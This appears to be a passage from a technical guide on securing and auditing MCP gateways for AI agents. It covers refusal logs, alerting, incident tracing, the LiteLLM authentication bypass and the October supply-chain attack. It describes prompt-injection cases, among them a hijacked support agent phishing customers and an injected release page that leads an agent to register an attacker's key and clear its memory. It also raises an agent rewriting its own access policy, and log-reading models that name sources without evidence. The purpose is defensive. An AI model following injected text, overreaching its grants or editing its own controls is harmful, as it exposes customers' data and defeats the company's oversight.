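caller:           support-agent
acting for:       customer 20871, who opened the ticket
tool:             lookup_customer
arguments:        customer = 20872
resource:         customer record 20872
decision:         refused
reason:           no active grant (grant covers record 20871 only)
policy version:   12
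approval:         not requested
result hash:      none (the call did not run)
previous record:  sha256 7c1e...
```

The task identifier links this call to the three before it, including the one that fetched the ticket. The gateway can take the identifier from the trace context, if the host sends it. The argument and the resource can differ, although they look redundant here. If the tool also accepted email addresses, the argument would be an address and the resource would be the matching record.

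Ting Liu considered a refusal record sufficient only if it included the caller, the operation, the resource, the decision and the reason. The record also had to be for that specific attempt, so one from an earlier call by the same agent didn't count. If a gateway refuses a request before identifying the caller, the record has to show that the identity is unknown.

The record of the first call, which fetched the ticket, does have a result hash. The company can later hash its own copy of the ticket to confirm that the agent read exactly that text, without keeping a second copy in the log. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) suggests hashing the parameters as well, to keep private data out of the log. That would do little to protect a five-digit customer number, because anyone with the log could hash all 100,000 possibilities and look for a match. And if an outgoing email contained stolen data, the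 company couldn't tell from the hash whose data it was.

### Failed calls as a warning

David C expects that attackers will usually have to refine an attack before it works, so failed tool calls may reveal it early. For the support agent, this signal is fairly clear, because a refused lookup is either an attack or a mistake. The model swapping two digits could explain one refusal, but not five refusals for five different records on the same ticket.

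For an agent with more varied work, alerting on every refusal would produce mostly false alarms. In Ting Liu's two experiments with live models, the access rules refused 241 writes, only ten of which would have served an attacker, even though most of the sessions contained an injected instruction.

Many failed attacks also leave no failed call in the log. GPT-6.1 never acted on the injected text in the first of those experiments, so a log of its calls would contain no sign of the attacker's goal. To find such attempts, the company would have to record and search the text the model reads. David C suggests logging enough to identify suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output, but a gateway can log only the part that passes through it.

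An attacker could also refine the attack on a private copy of a similar agent, since messages written for one model often worked on others in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's tests. The first unusual call in the company's log might then be the one that succeeds.

The NSA says logs should help detect repeated or malformed requests and authorisation failures. It recommends sending the logs to the organisation's existing security monitoring, such as a SIEM (security information and event management) system, which collects logs from many programs and searches them for suspicious patterns. An analyst could then see, for example, that the five refused lookups came from a customer account created that morning.

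### From the alert to the stop

A log prevents nothing unless someone or something acts on it, and the delay determines much of the harm. Take the earlier example of a hijacked agent that sends phishing emails to all 40,000 customers, with or without a limit of 20 an hour:

| Time until someone stops the agent | Messages at 20 an hour | Messages at five a second, with no limit |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 5 | 4,500 |
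| 6 hours | 120 | 40,000 |
| 64 hours (Friday 5 p.m. to Monday 9 a.m.) | 1,280 | 40,000 |

With the limit in place, responding in 15 minutes instead of six hours prevents 115 of the 120 messages. Even a six-hour response with the limit is far better than a 15-minute response without it.

The figure of five depends on the agent spacing its messages evenly. The company's rule allows 20 messages an hour, so a hijacked agent could send all 20 in the first minute. Stopping it after 15 minutes would then leave 20 victims.

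Software can respond faster than a person. After the third refused lookup, the gateway could revoke all of a ticket's grants, so the agent could make no more calls for it, and pass the ticket to an employee. In Ting Liu's tests on real servers, revoking a handle also blocked a later write that used it.

An automatic stop should cover only the ticket that triggered it. If three refusals switched off the whole agent, anyone with access to the public web form could shut down customer support. Stopping the whole agent makes sense for larger problems, such as a stolen access token, but an administrator would probably want to make that decision.

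Revoking an agent's access doesn't recall emails it has sent or records it has copied, but a complete log can reduce the number of customers the company has to warn. If the agent copied 3,000 of 40,000 customers' records before someone cut it off, the company can use the log to identify those 3,000 customers. Without a complete log, it may have to warn all 40,000.

### Attacks that succeed on the record

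When Ting Liu removed audit collection from HCP, all 18 scripted violations still failed, because logging records calls but doesn't block them. Removing grant matching let six of the violations succeed.

An attack can also succeed even when it is well logged. With only the connection checks in place, 11 of the 18 attempted violations succeeded and 14 left a sufficient record, so at least seven did both. Nobody read the log or revoked anything during these tests, so the tests don't measure how well logging helps to stop the next attempt.

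Some developers rely on logs alone. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) examined 1,723 open-source applications that connect to MCP servers. Of those it could fully classify, 16.4% logged their activity but had neither a list of enabled tools nor an approval step.

Many logs also record too little to be much use. According to the NSA, many MCP implementations either omit logging or record only minimal operational metadata, because the specification leaves the details to whoever builds them. The NSA gives no count, and the study of open-source applications found some logging in 90.8% of them. The two findings are compatible, because the study counted any application that logged some part of its use of MCP, such as connecting to a server. An application could be counted without recording a tool's arguments.

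*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test that ran existing agent logs through an automatic policy checker. The logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps. Without timestamps, an investigator can't tell whether 21 messages went out within an hour or over a week.

### Finding the text that caused a call

The record of the refused lookup shows what the agent tried to do but not which text led it to try. *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a 2026 survey, recommends linking each call's sources, arguments and output to whatever later used that output. A gateway can record the order of the calls but not how one influenced the next.

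For the support agent, a good guess at the source of an injection is often enough. If each ticket has its own conversation, the agent has read only the ticket, one customer record and a few notes, so the ticket is the most likely source. Finding the source is harder when an agent works for hours and reads hundreds of documents.

*AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an example in which a user asks an agent to copy a software release to GitHub. An injected instruction on the release page leads the agent to register an attacker's login key and later clear its own memory, in between steps of the legitimate job. An investigator who notices only the cleared memory needs to trace the attack back to the key, because the attacker can keep using it until someone revokes it.

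AgentTracer starts from a suspicious call and works backwards, using the user's request, the model's written reasoning and the records of tool calls. Its developers hid 600 successful attacks in five months of ordinary logs containing 9,000 harmless tool calls. In 94% of cases, AgentTracer found the exact log entry where the injected text came in. On a smaller set of 100 attacks, two general-purpose agents read the raw logs. Codex found the entry in 70% of cases and OpenClaw in 69%, and each recovered less than half of the malicious calls.

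Those results depend on information that a gateway lacks. When the researchers replaced the links drawn from the model's reasoning with the simple order of the calls, accuracy fell from 91% to 74%, and the share of malicious calls recovered fell from 90% to 59%. A company with only gateway logs should expect results closer to the lower figures, or worse, since it may not have the user's request either. AgentTracer also has to be given the suspicious call, so it can explain an incident only after something else has detected it.

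A small omission in a log can add hours to an investigation. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) describes an incident in which GPT-Researcher, an application that writes research reports, gave a user false information. Investigators could use the log to rule out invented facts and manipulated web pages, so the remaining explanation was a poisoned document in the user's knowledge base. But the log didn't show which function had loaded the document, so the false text could have entered at any of 1,518 places in the source code.

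Cai and colleagues built a tool, Origin, that identified the right place in all eight incidents they tested. It covers applications whose code fixes the order of steps, but not agents like the support agent, whose model chooses the next tool. The easier remedy is to record each document's source when the application loads it. The support company's gateway could do the same by logging the identifier of every internal note a search returns.

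### When a model reads the log

Investigators may want a language model to read long logs for them. Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* on 64 cases from AgentDojo's banking tasks. The agent had justified each action by citing inputs under short labels such as "in-3", and two models had to work out which records those labels referred to.

In 28 of the cases, the answer depended on a table linking labels to records. Without the table, the correct response was that the evidence was insufficient, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 named a source in 26 of the 28 cases and GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 21. Of these guesses, 22 and 12 respectively were right, which makes the guessing harder to notice. With the table, unsupported answers fell to four and five respectively. An ordinary program that matched labels to records handled every case correctly, including those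 where it should decline to answer.

A company needs evidence, rather than a plausible guess, to tell a customer whether their data leaked. It should therefore keep the identifiers that connect its records and use ordinary software to match the records.

A model that reads logs is also exposed to prompt injection, because logs contain text that attackers wrote. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* notes that attackers can steer agents that run IT systems by manipulating the operating data those agents read. If the support company uses a model to sort alerts, the malicious ticket could mislead that model too. The company can limit the harm by giving the model no tools and using fixed rules to revoke access. The model could still describe an attack as harmless, but it couldn't prevent or reverse the revocation.

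### Protecting the log

A full log contains everything the agent has handled, and attackers have started to steal such logs. Foma (2026) summarises an incident that Cursor, the coding assistant company, described in November. An attacker used an access key exposed at another company to copy stored records of coding sessions. A few of the records contained working credentials, affecting less than 0.01% of customers. The attacker used those credentials to get into Cursor's internal systems and place a malicious extension in its marketplace. Up to 5,000 users could have received the extension in the roughly 11 hours it was available.

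In October, attackers reached agent logs at Warp through one of its suppliers. Warp makes a development environment for coding agents. According to Bot Mutiny's *Warp Vendor Attack Exposed AI Agent Logs and Telemetry* (2026), the company detected the attack within hours, and its chief executive estimated that it may have affected roughly 1% of users. Warp had not said whether the data included prompts or credentials.

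Foma argues that software should remove secrets before it writes the record, because a later scan finds them only after they have been stored. This matters particularly for gateways, because the NSA recommends recording source information from HTTP headers, and the caller's access token is also in a header. Ting Liu's refusal records leave out tokens and protected content. The company can also delete detailed records after a few months, but then it can't investigate an attack it discovers later.

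An attacker who can edit the log can remove evidence of the attack. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends hash chains and append-only storage, which accepts new records but no changes to old ones. In a hash chain, each record contains the hash of the one before it, as in the last line of the sample. If someone changes record 500, its hash no longer matches the one stored in record 501.

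An attacker with control of the whole file could recalculate every later hash or cut off the end. The company should therefore regularly copy the latest hash to a system that neither the agent nor the gateway can change. Even then, the chain only shows that nobody has altered the records since that copy, not that they were accurate when the gateway wrote them.

Ting Liu's HCP has none of this protection and keeps its log in memory, where a crash would erase it. HCP produced 10,003 audit entries for 1,000 workflows of two calls each, or about five entries per call. At that rate, the support agent's 800 calls a day would produce about 4,000 entries, which is a trivial amount to store.

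Comparing two independent logs can reveal both tampering and missing traffic. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems from the Forensic Analysis of OpenClaw* (2026) points out that OpenClaw records each tool call's identifier in both the session transcript and the log files. A call that appears only in the log files suggests that someone edited the transcript. The support company could compare its gateway log with the customer database's own log in the same way. If a lookup appears only in the database's log, either it bypassed the gateway or the gateway's record of it was later lost.

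## Attacks on the gateway and gateway failures

The support company's gateway now holds the database key, controls which calls run and writes the logs an investigator would use. An attacker who takes over the gateway can use the key, ignore the rules and stop the logging without needing a prompt injection in a ticket to succeed.

### Many keys in one place

Suppose the company adds agents for finance, sales and personnel and connects them through the same gateway. The gateway still limits anyone who hijacks the support agent or steals its access token to the calls that the agent's grants allow. But anyone who takes over the gateway gets the keys for all four departments and can do more damage than a single hijacked agent could.

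LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that relays traffic to more than 100 model providers and to MCP servers. One installation can hold a key for every provider, run with its owner's cloud permissions and connect to internal tools. *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*, by the cloud security company Wiz, calls this "credential concentration". Some of Wiz's honeypots, which are decoy systems that record what attackers do to them, imitate LiteLLM.

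The servers behind a gateway offer little protection if it is hijacked, because they trust the credential it attaches to each call. The customer database, for example, would accept a lookup from a hijacked gateway like any other.

An attacker who hijacks a gateway can also attack the agents that use it. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* describes three flaws that together let an ordinary user become an administrator and run code on the gateway. The researchers then used the gateway to insert tool calls into agents such as Claude Code. A gateway that carries only MCP traffic never handles the model's responses, but an attacker could still use it to change tool descriptions and results.

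### The LiteLLM authentication bypass

The vulnerability CVE-2026-59822 let outsiders use the tools behind LiteLLM without a valid key. *Off Guard*, Wiz's account of the discovery (Shriki, 2026), traces the flaw to how LiteLLM's MCP endpoint checked credentials. The endpoint accepted both LiteLLM's own keys and tokens from outside services such as GitHub, which it passed on for the service's own server to check. When a credential wasn't a valid LiteLLM key, the endpoint treated it as a possible outside token and let the request continue with an empty record of who the caller was, even if the token was made up.

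According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-59822* (2026), an attacker could list the configured tools, call them and reach the services they connect to. This is another confused deputy problem, with the gateway as the deputy.

How much an attacker could reach depended on the gateway's access rules. LiteLLM has a setting that opens an MCP server to every key, and its documentation recommends this for low-risk tools such as calendars and internal knowledge bases. Shriki found that the setting also admitted callers with the empty record, so an administrator who meant to give access to all employees gave it to anyone who could connect to the gateway. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-12773* describes a closely related flaw that exposed servers with the same setting.

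MITRE's official record, *LiteLLM* (2026), dates from 8 July and rates the flaw 8.8 out of 10. Version 1.84.0 fixes it. Wiz's honeypots recorded attackers using the flaw, and on 2 September the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added it to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit. eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) gives 16 September as the deadline for federal systems.

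It was at least the third LiteLLM flaw in that catalogue in 2026. NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, lists one that CISA added in May. The Hacker News (2026) reported another in June. That flaw let any logged-in user run commands on the gateway's machine, and attackers used it to install cryptocurrency-mining software on Wiz's honeypots.

### Gateways with no key or the example key

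Some gateways are open to anyone even without a software flaw. In February 2026, Wiz scanned 3,074 LiteLLM gateways reachable from the internet. Shriki reports that 9.6% of them either accepted the example administrator key from LiteLLM's setup guide or required no authentication. The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways* (2026) gives the count as 294, of which 191 had no key set and 103 still had the example key.

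The scan covered only gateways reachable from the internet. People who leave gateways exposed are probably less careful than average, so the rate for all gateways may well be lower. The figure is also old. A second scan in August found more than 85,000 installations, but Wiz thinks most were honeypots or test systems and doesn't compare the two counts.

These mistakes also affect how serious other flaws are. LiteLLM lets administrators write their own guardrails as code, and Wiz found that such code could take over the gateway's container. Wiz presents this as a serious flaw, while LiteLLM rated it 2.1 out of 10 because the attacker must already have a highly privileged account. LiteLLM's rating makes sense for a gateway with a secret key, but anyone could have gained administrator access to the 294 gateways in the scan.

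### The Docker image label

Docker's MCP gateway runs each MCP server in a container, which limits what the server can reach on the machine. The server comes as a packaged image with a label that describes it. According to Docker's advisory, reproduced in CERT-Renater's *Argument injection via OCI image label YAML in Docker MCP Gateway* (2026), the gateway also accepted container settings from this label, such as which folders the server could open and which user account it ran under.

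An attacker could therefore use a malicious image to give the server access to the whole machine and run any code on it with administrator rights. The attack worked only if the victim selected the image or used a catalogue that drew on it. The flaw, CVE-2026-55887, affects versions 0.21.0 to 0.42.1. Since version 0.42.2, released in June 2026, the gateway takes only descriptive fields from the label.

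As with tool poisoning, a server's author used its description to control something else. But Docker's developers could fix this properly, because ordinary software, unlike a language model, can keep a description separate from a setting.

GitLab's *CVE-2025-64443* (2025) describes a flaw in Docker's gateway that came before the label flaw and let a malicious website operate the tools behind a visitor's gateway. It affected two of the gateway's network modes but not the default mode.

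### When a check stops working

Gateways also fail without an attacker. If the content filter runs on an outside service and that service stops responding, the gateway can either pass tool results on unfiltered (failing open) or hold them back (failing closed).

During a random outage, failing open would lead to few successful attacks. The agent handles 20 tickets an hour. At the earlier figure of 1,000 malicious tickets a year, about one ticket in 40 is malicious, and the model follows the instructions in one in 100 of those. Running without the filter would therefore lead to one successful attack, on average, in every 200 hour-long outages. Failing closed would delay 20 tickets in each of those outages.

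Processing tickets while the filter is down is riskier if attackers can cause the outage, for instance by overloading the filter, because they can then send malicious tickets during it. A reasonable compromise is to let the agent read tickets and draft replies, but require an employee to approve each reply until the filter is working again.

The grant check should always fail closed, because it is the control that still works after the model has been fooled. STAR Labs' *Race Against The Patch* (2026) describes a version of LiteLLM that failed open when one optional setting was turned on, giving callers the administrator's identity if the database failed. The authentication bypass was also a case of failing open, because the request continued after the key check failed.

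A gateway that fails closed stops every agent in the company when it goes down. Running several copies helps if one machine crashes, but a mistake in the shared policy affects all the copies at once.

### Old keys and editable rules

In October 2026, an attacker published a malicious version of LiteLLM by exploiting several ordinary lapses at the company that develops it. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) gives the company's account. On 27 May, someone put a configuration file in a public code repository. The file contained the master key to an internal platform for running agents. The company noticed, removed the file and identified the keys it had to revoke, but never revoked this one. The attacker used it on 10 October, 136 days after the file was posted. If the key had expired after 30 days, it would no longer have worked.

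The platform's agents proposed code changes on GitHub, so they needed only permission to open pull requests. But the company had given the platform a token belonging to the owner of its whole GitHub organisation. With that token, the attacker could change any repository and the rules that protect it.

The attacker first tried to change the release process through the normal review but couldn't get the change approved. The attacker then used the owner's token to switch off the restrictions. A release normally also needed approval from a special account tied to a physical device in the office, but earlier that week the company had relaxed this rule to let any two engineers approve a release, and the attacker had stolen tokens from two engineers. Wang adds that the owner's token could also have removed the approval rule.

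An agent that can edit its own policy creates the same problem. If the support agent could write to the folder that holds the gateway's policy, an injected instruction could lead it to add a rule granting access to all 40,000 records, and the gateway would then enforce the new policy correctly. The company should keep the policy where neither the agent's nor the gateway's credentials can change it, and have administrators edit it through a separate login.

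The malicious version was on PyPI, the main public library of Python software, for about two hours on 21 October. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports about 49,000 downloads. The software stole credentials from machines that installed it, and the attacker was trying stolen Amazon cloud logins within about four and a half hours of the upload. No affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach when Martin wrote, five days after the release.

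### Mixed-up tenants

A gateway often serves several tenants, meaning departments or client companies whose data it has to keep apart. Suppose the support company's gateway saves recent results to avoid repeated lookups, and files them by tool name and customer number. The finance agent looks up customer 20871 and receives the record with its payment details. When the support agent then makes the same lookup, the gateway returns the saved copy, including payment details the support agent should not see. This happens without an attacker, and with every grant set correctly, because the gateway did not also file the results by caller.

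Long-running jobs carry a similar risk. The latest version of MCP has no sessions, so a server can't assume that whoever asks for a job's result also started it. Kale (2026) therefore argues in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that servers must tie each job to the caller's identity rather than to a connection.

### Giving the gateway less to lose

The support company's largest risk is that the gateway holds one key to all 40,000 customer records. Separate keys for each ticket would help only if the gateway couldn't issue them to itself. The company could move the broad key to a secret broker, a separate service that stores and issues keys. When the ticket system confirms that a ticket is open, the broker issues a key that works only for that customer's record and expires after 30 minutes. The gateway attaches this key to the lookup, and the agent never receives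 it.

At 20 tickets an hour, about ten such keys are valid at any time. An attacker who controlled the gateway for an eight-hour day could read the records of about 160 customers instead of 40,000. The number would be higher if the attacker could also open tickets in other customers' names. The broker is a valuable target too, but it can be a much smaller program than the gateway, and it never has to process the text of a ticket.

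Zero Day Initiative (2026) describes a beta version of Docker Desktop that stored MCP credentials as plain text, so other programs on the machine could read them. Encrypting stored keys doesn't protect the copy that a running gateway uses, and Wiz recorded attackers reading LiteLLM's master key from the program's memory. A key that expires in half an hour is much less useful to attackers.

The customer database should check these narrow keys itself, so that it also refuses lookups that get through a flaw like the LiteLLM bypass. Wiz similarly advises protecting every service connected through MCP as if it were directly on the internet. A database that can't check such keys would need a small program in front of it to do so.

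Isolation limits how far an attacker can get from one compromised part. Each MCP server should run in its own container, with no access to the other servers' keys or the gateway's settings, so that a malicious translation server can't read the database key. The gateway's own connections also need limits, because in Wiz's tests administrator access to LiteLLM also gave access to the cloud credentials of the machine it ran on. LiteLLM's developers treat administrators as trusted and have not changed this. According to Agent Security Index, agentgateway 1.7.0 blocks some connections to the internal addresses where cloud machines obtain their credentials, and the Obot gateway can host MCP servers in isolation.

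### How quickly to update

CISA listed the LiteLLM bypass 56 days after the official record appeared, so a company that updated within a week would have been protected well before the listing. Even a week may be too slow, since Wiz finds that attackers often start using a flaw as soon as the fix appears in public code. For this reason, LiteLLM now gives users the fixes for its most severe flaws through a private channel before publishing them.

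But anyone who installed version 1.107.0 of LiteLLM immediately got the malware. The support company could install security fixes the day it learns of them, after checking the announcement, and wait a few days before installing routine updates, which would have been long enough to avoid the malware in October. If the company can't update at once, CyberExperts recommends blocking access to the gateway's MCP routes until it can. If outsiders could have reached a vulnerable gateway, the company should also replace every key the gateway could use.

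### One gateway or many direct connections

Without a gateway, the keys would be spread over many machines, and someone would have to configure and update each connection separately. Kale cites a scan by the security company Censys that found 12,520 MCP services on the public internet in April 2026. Some may have been properly protected, but MCP doesn't require authentication, so each service's protection depends on whoever set it up.

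Suppose a company has 20 systems, each with its own direct connection, and each connection has an independent 2% chance of compromise in a year. The chance of at least one compromise is

1 − (1 − 0.02)²⁰ ≈ 33%

and the company loses 0.4 systems a year on average. Now suppose it connects all 20 through one gateway that also has a 2% chance of compromise, and that nobody can go around it. The average loss is still 0.4 systems, but the company has a 98% chance of losing nothing and a 2% chance of losing all 20. For a company that could survive losing one system but not all of them, that is a worse position.

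The gateway does better on average than direct connections only if its chance of compromise is below 2%. The chance may be lower than that because one team can update and monitor a single gateway more easily than 20 connections, or higher because attackers will put more effort into a target that holds 20 keys. The calculation leaves out prompt injection, which is the reason for having a gateway. Direct connections can also enforce narrow permissions, but the company would have to build the controls separately for all 20.

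The company can also split its 20 systems evenly among four gateways, each with its own keys and administrators. An attacker who steals one gateway's keys would then get access to five systems instead of 20. A flaw in the gateway software would still affect all four, so the company would have to update them all.
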